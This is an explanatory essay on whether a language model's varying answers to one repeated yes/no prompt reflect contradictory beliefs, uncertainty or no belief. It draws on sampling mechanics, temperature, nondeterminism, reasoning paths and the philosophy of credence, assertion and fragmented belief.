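# When varying answers from a language model show uncertainty rather than contradictory beliefs

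## How one prompt produces different answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece by a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose someone asks a model exactly the same yes-or-no question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and gets 60 "yes" answers and 40 "no" answers.

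Those counts could come from a model that has contradictory beliefs, one that is uncertain, or one that has no opinion and picks answers at random. An uncertain model would be like a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60%, which involves no contradiction. The counts could also have some other explanation. They look the same in each case, so to tell which explanation is right, one has to know where the variation comes from.

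### From scores to a drawn word

Models handle text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the cycle that produces text. The model takes in everything written so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. In the tutorial's toy example, four tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

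The software running the model makes a random choice only after the model has computed the probabilities. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then generates a pseudo-random number in that range and picks the token whose interval contains it. In the running example, suppose the model answers with a single token and "yes" and "no" share practically all the probability. "Yes" then covers the range from 0 to 0.6 and "no" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.35 gives "yes" and a draw of 0.71 gives "no". For longer answers, the software appends the chosen token to the text and has the model compute probabilities for the next one. Each finished answer is called a *sample*.

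Given the same text, numerical conditions and weights (the billions of numbers that training has set), a network performs the same operations in the same order, so Hydari and Iqbal warn against imagining that the network itself explores random paths. In the 60/40 case, if the answer is a single token, the runs that end in "yes" and the runs that end in "no" are the same computation up to the draw. The model has not settled on "yes" in some runs and "no" in others before it writes anything. Someone who also fixes the seed, the starting point of the pseudo-random numbers, will get the same answer every time.

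A model's *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities of it giving each distinct answer to a fixed prompt under fixed settings. An *answer frequency* is the share of samples that give a particular answer, and it estimates that answer's probability in the distribution.

The logits result from training. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe pretraining as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities come close to those of the next token in a huge body of internet text. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well, and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that models that reason in writing are often rewarded for a correct final answer even if the reasoning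 was invalid. Each stage shapes the answer distribution, but none is directly designed to make it express a degree of belief.

### Temperature and truncation

Before the draw, the software can reshape the probabilities. The main control is the *temperature*, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. With only two tokens, the split at a given temperature depends only on the difference between their logits. A 60/40 split at temperature 1 means odds of 1.5 to 1, or a logit difference of about 0.41. A temperature of $T$ raises those odds to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises to 69%.

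| Temperature | Odds of "yes" against "no" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% | 45% |

A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers this setting normally picks the most probable token each time, a method called greedy decoding. The model in the example would then answer "yes" in every run.

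The weights and logits are identical in every row of the table, so anyone who reads the frequency of "yes" as the model's confidence has to specify a temperature and justify that choice. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that the choice of temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". This is a fair description of the outputs, but it fits the inside of the model less well because the computation up to the logits has not changed.

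Truncation is a cruder control. Under *top-p* sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. (*Top-k* sampling keeps a set number of tokens, k, instead.) With p at 0.9, the 60/40 split stays the same, because "yes" alone does not reach 0.9. With p at 0.6 or below, "no" is removed. A more lopsided split can lose its less likely answer even when p is high, so samples can agree perfectly because of this setting. For example, if a model's probabilities are 97/3 and p is 0.95, the 3% answer will never appear, however many samples someone collects.

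AI companies increasingly prevent outsiders from changing these settings. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), requests that set the temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Anthropic also rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings either. A researcher who counts answers from such a model can check only one row of the table.

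### The same probabilities, nearly

A fixed prompt should give the same probabilities every time, but in practice rounding causes small differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to the way servers group requests from many users into batches. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions and depends on how busy the server is. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users can't control who else is sending requests.

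A model's text can vary even at temperature 0 because, when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits of their scores can swap their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. In tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time at that setting, and Meta's llama3.1-8b under a tenth of the time. These figures measure changes in the text, and a reworded reply can still give the same answer.

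Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the probabilities themselves vary by running questions from a general-knowledge test 50 times each, in batches with other questions, on four models and four kinds of processor. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% had probabilities that varied by as much as 5%. These overall figures understate the variation in the 60/40 case, because most of those tokens had probabilities near 0 or 1, where the softmax is almost flat, and the variation was concentrated between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the logit difference by 0.1 would move a probability of 99% to 99.1%, but one of 60% to 62.4%.

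So the split in the example may vary by a few percentage points from one request to the next. Noise that small cannot turn a 99/1 split into a 60/40 split, and at temperature 0 it would rarely reverse a 20-point lead. At ordinary temperatures, nearly all of the variation in a one-token answer comes from random sampling.

### Answers that follow reasoning

Many current models do not answer with one token. They first write out a stretch of reasoning, sometimes hidden from the user, and on some models the user cannot switch this off: Anthropic describes the reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, which it launched in November 2026, as always on. The software samples the reasoning token by token like any other text, so each run reaches the final "yes" or "no" by way of a different passage. The probability of "yes" is then an average over all the passages $r$ that the model might write in response to the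 question $q$:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(\text{yes} \mid q, r)$$

This is a different quantity from the probability of "yes" when the model answers at once, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes, and the two can differ. Suppose that 60% of the passages argue for "yes" and leave it with a probability of 99%, while the other 40% argue for "no" and leave "yes" with a probability of 1%. The model still answers "yes" in about 60% of runs, but someone who looked only at the final token would conclude that it was almost certain of "yes" on some runs and almost certain of "no" on others.

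*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) took responses from GPT-3.5, an old model, and resampled the rest of the text from each successive token. The preceding text nearly determined the last few tokens, but a single token earlier in the response could change the answer. In the paper's illustration, a passage that gives the current year as 2021 leads to Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, and one that gives it as 2024 leads to King Charles. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability shifted to a wrong name, Mia Sara.

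In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to sixteen newer open-weight models. They cut the reasoning off at chosen points, had the model finish many times from each point, and counted the final answers. In one case, 12 was the most common answer at first, but 18 later overtook it. Their classification also includes errors due to chance, where the correct answer is still the most likely at the end of the reasoning but the model samples a wrong one. Two samples that contradict each other may therefore have diverged early, through different arguments, or only at the last step.

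When a model reasons before answering, the 60/40 count over whole runs can contain information about doubt that the probability of the answer token has lost. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches, and the probability it gave that wrong answer rose as its written reasoning approached it. The researchers argue that by the end of the reasoning, the answer token's probability mostly reflects agreement with what the model has just written. The share of complete runs that agreed with one another remained a good guide to which answers were correct.

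### Words for belief and confidence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is likely but not certain. A *full belief* has no degree. Someone who fully believes the shop is open simply walks there. Keeling and Street describe how researchers infer credences from samples. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the researchers infer that it is about 95% confident that he directed the film. This inference needs an argument, because the trials measure how often the model gives an answer, whereas a credence, if the model has one, is a state of the model.

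*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated forecaster is 80% confident in each of many claims, about 80% of them are true. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so the single question in the running example can't reveal it. Measuring it would require collecting many questions that the model each answers "yes" 60% of the time, then checking whether "yes" is correct for about 60% of them.

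The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. If a confidence score has an AUROC of 0.8 for detecting correct answers, a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Welch and colleagues stress that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. A model that is right on 60% of all questions and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Similarly, halving all of a well-calibrated model's confidence scores ruins its calibration without changing the ranking.

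### How little ten samples reveal

All of these measures need an answer frequency to work on, and researchers often estimate it from few samples. If the true probability of "yes" is $p$ and the $n$ samples are independent, the standard error of the observed frequency, its typical distance from the truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true rate of answering "yes" is 60%, the standard error over ten samples is about 15 percentage points. Four to eight "yes" answers would be unremarkable, and "no" would win the majority about one time in six. Six "yes" answers out of ten is also an ordinary result for a model whose true split is 50/50, and would occur about 9% of the time if the true split were 80/20.

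The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. It is about 5 percentage points with a hundred samples and about 1.5 with a thousand. It takes roughly a hundred samples for a 60/40 split to differ from an even one by two standard errors. Welch and colleagues drew ten outputs per question, which can be enough to compare methods across a benchmark, where the errors partly average out. On any one question, a drop from seven "yes" answers in one batch of ten to four in the next is no evidence that the model's answer distribution has changed.

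## Contradictory beliefs, one uncertain belief, or no settled belief

Someone who sees 60 "yes" answers and 40 "no" answers might conclude that the model contradicts itself. *Belief inconsistency* means holding attitudes that cannot all be right together, and the plainest case is believing both a claim and its negation. The argument that the model does this has three premises:

1. Whoever asserts a claim fully believes it.
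2. In 60 of the samples the model asserts the claim, and in the other 40 it asserts the claim's negation.
3. One believer stands behind all the samples, and its beliefs do not change between them.

If all three premises are true, this believer fully believes both the claim and its negation. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

### What a forced answer expresses

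In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something conveys that you believe it, so the second half takes back what the first conveyed. The oddness goes away if the speaker isn't asserting the first half. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil, Robin, who reads aloud from a worksheet that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it.

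Zheng and colleagues tested such sentences on twelve language models, which accepted them far more often from someone reading aloud than from someone making a sincere statement. The models also judged that speakers say what they believe, even when it goes against their own evidence. But when the models had to infer a speaker's beliefs from her words, their inferences did not match these judgments. The researchers conclude that the models know which sentences sound paradoxical but don't apply the underlying rule, that speakers should believe what they assert, when working out what someone believes. Whether a model's own "yes" is evidence of a belief is a separate question.

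Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) examine the question in *AI Assertion* and also consider people who use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. *Chatting with Bots* places chatbots in an intermediate category of "proto-assertors".

Even people can give answers they don't fully believe when a question forces a choice. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) imagine a game-show contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host tells her to guess, she says 1760, but nobody would take her to be convinced of that date. A prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" puts a model in a similar position.

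Horowitz (2026) argues in *Guesswork* that someone who must choose between two answers, and who cares only about being right, should guess the one in which she has higher credence. She doesn't have to believe it. If the options are that the moon is made of green cheese and that the next seven cars to pass will all be green Toyotas, she should guess the Toyotas, though both are almost certainly false.

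A "no" can therefore be a guess, but Horowitz's rule is also a problem for reading the 60/40 split as a credence of 0.6, because the only sensible guess with that credence is "yes" every time. On questions where 0.6 is the right level of confidence, always answering "yes" is right 60% of the time, while answering "yes" at random in 60% of cases and "no" in the rest is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The 40 "no" answers come from the sampling software, and at temperature 0 the model would say "yes" every time, as Horowitz's guesser would. Reading the split as a credence therefore requires treating the probabilities as the model's attitude and the random draw as a separate step that adds nothing to that attitude.

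### When a credence amounts to a full belief

A model with a credence of 0.6 in a claim might still fully believe it. On one popular view, people fully believe a claim when their credence in it reaches some threshold. *Formal Representations of Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this view the Lockean thesis and puts the threshold between 1/2 and 1. If the threshold is 0.9, a model with a credence of 0.6 in the claim and 0.4 in its negation believes neither and suspends judgment. If the threshold is 0.55, the model believes the claim. The model can't believe both at any threshold above 1/2, because the two credences add up to 1.

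Philosophers disagree about how high the threshold is. *Belief is weak* (2016) defends the view that believing something only requires thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst argue that assertion is no more demanding than belief. In their example, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food for dinner, and smaller chances of Chinese, Thai and Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can naturally reply, "He'll bring Indian." By this standard, a model with a credence of 0.6 may both believe and assert "yes". Its 40 "no" answers would go against that belief without showing that it also believes "no".

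Mandelkern and Dorst even allow that a person can believe something they consider less than 50% likely. Suppose Claire has 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Asked who will win, a person can reasonably say "Claire", although her chance is only 25%. Asked whether Claire will win, yes or no, the same person would presumably say "no". One coherent set of credences can produce answers that sound contradictory, but only because the questions differ, whereas in the running example the question is always the same.

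The threshold view does permit inconsistency across many claims. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone with a threshold of 0.99 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, even though nothing is wrong with the credences behind them. This is the lottery paradox, and it can't arise from a single claim and its negation.

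### One state behind both answers

The premise that all the samples come from one believer is most plausible when the model answers with a single token. The network's *state*, meaning everything it has computed by the time the software draws that token, is the same in every run apart from rounding differences.

Whatever a model believes just before it answers must depend on its weights and what it has computed from the prompt. The model therefore has the same beliefs whether sampling then produces "yes" or "no".

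This single-state argument supports the third premise, but it makes the first harder to accept. If the "yes" answers showed that a model in this state fully believes the claim, the "no" answers would equally show that it fully believes the negation in the same state. A single credence of 0.6 in the claim would explain both kinds of answer.

The argument does not establish how the state is structured internally, so the state could still contain conflicting representations. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, builds up its logits from the contributions of many components. In the 60/40 case, the logit difference of 0.41 could come from a few weak contributions, or from one group of components that adds 5.41 toward "yes" and another that adds 5.00 toward "no". The model would answer "yes" 60% of the time either way.

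Strong contributions on both sides can reflect one uncertain belief rather than two contradictory ones. A juror who has heard a convincing witness for each side may end up 60% sure that the defendant is guilty, and so may a juror who has heard almost no evidence. To establish that a model has contradictory beliefs, a researcher would have to show that each of the conflicting representations guides the model's behavior in some circumstances.

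Researchers have tried to read beliefs directly from a model's internal numbers. They train a small program, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the model takes a sentence to be true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two such methods and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways.

The single-state argument also applies only up to the first sampled token. Written reasoning, as noted earlier, can leave some runs nearly certain of "yes" and others nearly certain of "no". It would be fair to describe those runs as having come to opposite conclusions, even though they all started from the same state. (Experiments that branch a model after shared reasoning can show when the runs part ways.)

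### Fragmented belief

People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis gives an example from his life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis says he believed each of these things but never all three together. His beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he put the three beliefs together, he decided that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

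According to Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, someone with these beliefs would point across the street if asked which way is north while walking along Nassau Street, but along the tracks if asked on the train. No single consistent map explains both answers. Egan argues that a single inconsistent map would not explain them either, because Lewis does not give up or choose directions at random. He acts like someone who has an atlas and uses one page on the street and another on the train.

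Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of the idea, argued that a coherent picture of the world can guide each of a person's actions even if no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this into a table in which each row gives a person's credences for one kind of situation. A perfectly coherent person needs only one row. One of their examples is a crossword solver who can't think of an English word ending in "MT", although she knows how to spell "dreamt". Her credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in the row for working on the puzzle with the word in mind, and low in the row for working on it without the word in mind.

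Suppose a researcher asks a question in five wordings, 100 times each. If a model has a credence of 0.6 and its answer frequencies match its credences, it will answer "yes" about 60% of the time to every wording. A model with contradictory beliefs might always answer "yes" to three of the wordings and always answer "no" to the other two. Both models answer "yes" about 60% of the time overall, but the second never varies its answer to the same wording.

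A 60/40 split on one fixed prompt is poor evidence of fragmentation, because the situation is the same each time and the same fragment should guide every one-token answer. If each random draw counted as a new situation with its own fragment, any behavior would count as fragmented belief. Egan warns that a theory that divides situations too finely only lists what a person does and explains none of it, as do Elga and Rayo (2019) in *Fragmentation and information access*. Norby is more skeptical, arguing in *Against fragmentation* that the term "fragment" picks out nothing psychological in the cases where philosophers usually use it.

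Fragmentation is a better explanation when a model reasons in writing, because the text it has just written can change its situation, as the stated year did in the earlier example about the British head of state. If different passages of reasoning can bring up different fragments in this way, a fragmented model could give contradictory answers to the same prompt.

Two fragments can also be active at once. Egan adapts a case from Stalnaker about a chess player who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. Similarly, a model might write that a programming library has no function for some task and then call such a function in its code.

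### A question with no settled answer

A model may also have no attitude to the claim. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly sticks to one object. According to the paper, a chatbot told to think of an object without naming it does not choose one, but makes up each answer as the game goes on, keeping it consistent with the answers so far.

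If the human gives up, the chatbot might say that the object was a violin. But if the human regenerates that message, the chatbot will sometimes name something else, perhaps a cello, that also fits all its earlier answers. If it had chosen the violin at the start, it would have named the violin again.

Suppose the chatbot names a violin in 60% of the regenerated messages and a cello in 40%. These percentages only show how likely it is to name each object. It would be odd to say the chatbot is 60% confident that it was thinking of a violin, because it had not chosen any object. It doesn't have contradictory beliefs about the object either.

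A model may have no opinion on a factual question, even though the question has a right answer. If the subject hardly came up in its training, the model might answer "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether a claim is true, because "yes" is the more common reply to questions phrased that way. It might then also answer "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether the claim is false. Read as credences, those frequencies would add up to 1.2, whereas coherent credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

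Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. If a model names an object in its hidden reasoning and the software keeps that text in the context, the model should reveal the same object every time the user regenerates the final message. The model's answer can therefore become settled during its reasoning.

### Who the believer would be

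The premise that all the samples come from one believer also depends on what the believer is. It might be the model's weights, which are the same in every run. But weights compute nothing without a prompt, so their beliefs would have to be tendencies to respond in certain ways to many different prompts. The answers to one prompt are then only a small part of the evidence about those beliefs.

The believer might instead be an *instance*, which is a model's weights together with the text in its context. Just before a one-token answer, the hundred instances in the running example are practically identical, so they share whatever beliefs they have. After written reasoning, they may differ. If one instance's reasoning ends in "yes" and another's ends in "no", the two disagree, as two people might, but neither has to hold contradictory beliefs.

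Shanahan and colleagues see a language model as a simulator that can play many characters. They deny that the simulator has beliefs of its own, though a character can appear to have them. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions, as a knowledgeable person would have in 2018. On this view, a hundred runs could be like a poll of a hundred characters, 60 of whom think "yes" and 40 "no".

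Their 2023 paper deals mainly with models before the further training that turns them into assistants. Companies use that training to give their chatbots a particular persona, so a chatbot is less likely to answer a plain factual question as a different character each time, though a single character could still be undecided about the answer.

The answers alone cannot settle whether the believer is the weights, each instance or a character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is easy to catch a model asserting contradictory things, but hard to know which of them it believes if it takes no actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses a practical standard from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if its actions are sufficiently predictable on the assumption that it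 is rational and has them. A researcher can try applying this standard to each candidate and see which one predicts the model's behavior best when treated as the believer.

### What each hypothesis predicts

There are four main hypotheses about the 60/40 split. The model may have a single credence of 0.6, or it may have conflicting beliefs that guide it in different situations. It may form a firm belief in each run, with some instances believing "yes" and others "no". Or it may have no belief about the matter. Researchers need more than the answers to one prompt to tell these apart.

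Researchers can ask the model for a *stated probability*, which it reports in words or numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt, however, that a model asked about its beliefs looks inward to find them, since it only needs to give a reasonable answer that accords with its training. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' stated probabilities broke basic rules of probability. It also cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that researchers judge beliefs by their accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use instead of relying on one verbal report.

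Bets test whether a belief guides decisions. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if the right answer is "yes". A model with a credence of 0.6 in "yes" that tries to make as much money as possible on average should pay up to 60 cents for it, and up to 40 cents for a similar ticket on "no". A model with conflicting beliefs might pay 90 cents for the "yes" ticket under one wording of the question and 90 cents for the "no" ticket under another. It would then have spent $1.80 on two tickets that together pay $1.

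Researchers can also show the model an answer opposite to the one it has just given. An unsure model should give that answer some weight, depending on its source, and should change its own answer more readily than a convinced model would.

The table shows what each hypothesis typically predicts at temperature 1. More than one hypothesis can be true of the same model. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.6 before it reasons and a firm belief afterwards.

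| Hypothesis | Repeated answers | Stated probability of "yes" | Bets | Reaction to a contrary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credence of 0.6 | About 60/40 under every wording, if frequencies match credences | About 60% each time | Pays up to 60 cents for "yes" and 40 cents for "no" | Adjusts its credence according to how reliable the source is |
| Conflicting beliefs | Mostly the same for one wording, but different for others; mixed if reasoning brings up different fragments | High in some situations, low in others | Prices depend on the situation and can guarantee a loss | May notice the conflict and revise its beliefs |
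| Firm beliefs that differ by instance | Split between runs after reasoning | Near 100% in some runs, near 0% in others | Each instance bets heavily on its own answer | Defends its own answer unless the new evidence is strong |
| No belief | Any split, which may change with irrelevant details of wording | No stable relation to the answers | No stable price | Tends to go along with whatever the context suggests |

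## Whether answer frequencies can be read as degrees of belief

A model with a credence of 0.6 will answer "yes" in about 60% of samples only if its answer frequencies match its credences. The best reason to expect this match is how pretraining scores a model's predictions of text.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining scores each prediction by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Suppose that after some kind of question "yes" comes next 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

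$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the model gives "yes" a probability $p$ of exactly 0.6. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 instead, its loss is a little lower whenever "yes" comes next but much higher whenever "no" does, so its average loss is 0.984. If it gave "yes" a probability of 1, its loss would be infinite the first time "no" came next.

One reason a model might split its answers 60/40 on a question with one right answer is that it can't memorize everything in its training text. Suppose the text includes thousands of questions about whether some obscure person was born before 1900. "Yes" is right for 60% of them, and the model has learned nothing that helps it tell the cases apart. It then has to give "yes" about the same probability each time, and its loss is lowest if that probability is 0.6. A sensible person with the same information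 would have the same credence. By this argument, a model that is unsure of a fact should divide its probability between the answers according to how likely each is to be right.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to longer answers and to models that are far from perfect. If a model's most common answer is right on only 60% of the questions where it gives that answer 70% of the time, shifting ten points of probability away from that answer on each of these questions would lower the model's loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 if there are only two answers). They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They support this assumption with partial results but do not prove it.

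They argue that an adjustment is easy if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. It doesn't have to know which answer is right. They tested this on *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Each model saw five example questions with answers and then answered each test question 50 times at temperature 1. When the models answered trivia or math questions in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, even those with under a billion weights.

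### Turning token probabilities into a credence

Calibration makes a model's answer frequencies useful to other people. To call them the model's own degrees of belief, one needs a rule that connects probabilities of tokens to credences in claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose such a rule, which they call the *Minimal Assent Connection*. It starts from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. Let $A$ be the total probability of all the replies that agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and let $D$ be the total probability of all the replies that disagree. The model's credence in the claim is then

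$$cr(p) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

The rule ignores replies that avoid the question, such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this", and replies about the model's own confidence, such as "I am quite sure that p". In the running example, "yes" and "no" together have nearly all the probability, so the rule gives a credence of 0.6.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think every model has beliefs for this rule to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a base model only have to help predict text, which is often false. They therefore argue that base models generally lack beliefs, but that further training can make truth part of the purpose of a model's states. For example, people might reward truthful answers, or developers might train the model on text they have selected for being true.

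This makes the two arguments hard to combine. The log-loss argument works best for base models, which on this view generally have no beliefs. The models that might have beliefs have had further training, which can change their answer distributions for reasons unrelated to log loss.

### The assumption behind counting answers

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state what researchers assume when they treat counts of answers as confidence. They distinguish two distributions over the possible answers to a question $x$. The first, $c(x, \cdot)$, gives the model's credence that each answer is correct. The second, $g(x, \cdot)$, gives the probability that a sample will express each answer. *Sampling faithfulness* is the assumption that, at the temperature used for the test,

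$$g(x, \cdot) = c(x, \cdot)$$

for every question. Both distributions treat differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer, and differently worded versions of a question as one question.

The two distributions describe different kinds of uncertainty. A credence of 0.6 concerns a settled fact that the model doesn't know, while a 60% chance of sampling "yes" concerns a random draw that hasn't happened yet. Matta and colleagues point out that the definitions don't make the two equal, although most research that measures confidence by repeated sampling implicitly treats them as equal. They use $c$ as an ideal against which to test a model's behavior, and don't assume that any model really has a coherent set of credences.

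Sampling faithfulness, the assumption that answer frequencies match the model's credences, can't hold at every temperature. A 60/40 split at temperature 1 becomes 69/31 at 0.5, and a single credence can't equal both 0.60 and 0.69. With two possible answers, only a 50/50 or 100/0 split stays the same at every temperature. Matta and colleagues drew their own samples at 0.5, so if the assumption is true at temperature 1, their frequencies generally overstate the model's confidence in its most frequent answer.

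### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street examine three rules for getting from token probabilities to credences, which they call bridge principles, and reject all of them. A variant of the running example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a model can reply freely, and the probabilities of its replies are:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 45% |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "sure" | 9% |
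| "No" | 30% |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 6% |
| Anything else | 10% |

The *simple* principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "yes", which is 0.45. Counting only "yes" is arbitrary, because "sure" and "absolutely" express the same answer.

The *additive* principle adds up all the ways of agreeing, which gives 0.54. The ways of disagreeing add up to 0.36, so the two totals sum to 0.90 rather than 1. The remainder includes replies that express no view on the question, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke".

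The *normalised* principle divides the probability of agreeing by the combined probability of agreeing and disagreeing, which gives 0.54/0.90, or 0.6. Keeling and Street object that the leftover 10% may also include "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express attitudes to the claim too. They argue that if "yes" counts because of what it means, there is the same reason to count "probably". But it isn't clear how. A 12% chance of saying "probably", for example, involves two measures of confidence, the 12% and the word itself, and no obvious formula combines them.

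The Minimal Assent Connection uses the same formula as the normalised principle, but Hofweber and colleagues leave out "probably" so that they can ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences. If those expressions helped determine the credences, the comparison would be partly circular. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first half expresses agreement with the claim and the second half describes the speaker.

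This answers the objection that the exclusion is arbitrary, but excluding hedged answers can still discard most of the evidence. Suppose a model replies "probably" 80% of the time, "yes" 19% and "no" 1%. The rule counts only the "yes" and "no" answers, so it gives the model a credence of 0.95, although a person who usually says "probably" is unlikely to be that sure. The running example avoids this problem because its prompt leaves no room for hedging.

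### Which temperature, and which wording

Keeling and Street also consider whether temperature rules out the whole approach, since changing it alters the answer frequencies but not the model's weights, where any credences must be. They reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. A similar reply works for truncation, because top-p sampling with p set to 1 removes no tokens, so the samples follow the probabilities the model learned.

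The log-loss argument supports using temperature 1, because the loss is normally computed from the probabilities at that temperature. The Minimal Assent Connection can therefore adopt the same setting. Keeling and Street conclude that the right settings remove a distortion but do not show that the answers reflect credences. They say that a positive explanation of why the answers would reflect credences is still missing. Nakkiran and colleagues supplied part of that explanation the following year. Their work explains why a base model's answer frequencies should follow the chances of being right, but not why those frequencies should count as the model's own attitude.

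Wording is a harder problem. A model may give different probabilities of "yes" to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. Keeling and Street object that any bridge principle must favor one wording over the others. The Minimal Assent Connection always uses "Is it the case that p?", which makes results comparable but doesn't explain why that wording should reveal what the model believes. Averaging over many wordings would be less arbitrary, but Keeling and Street think this would need its own justification.

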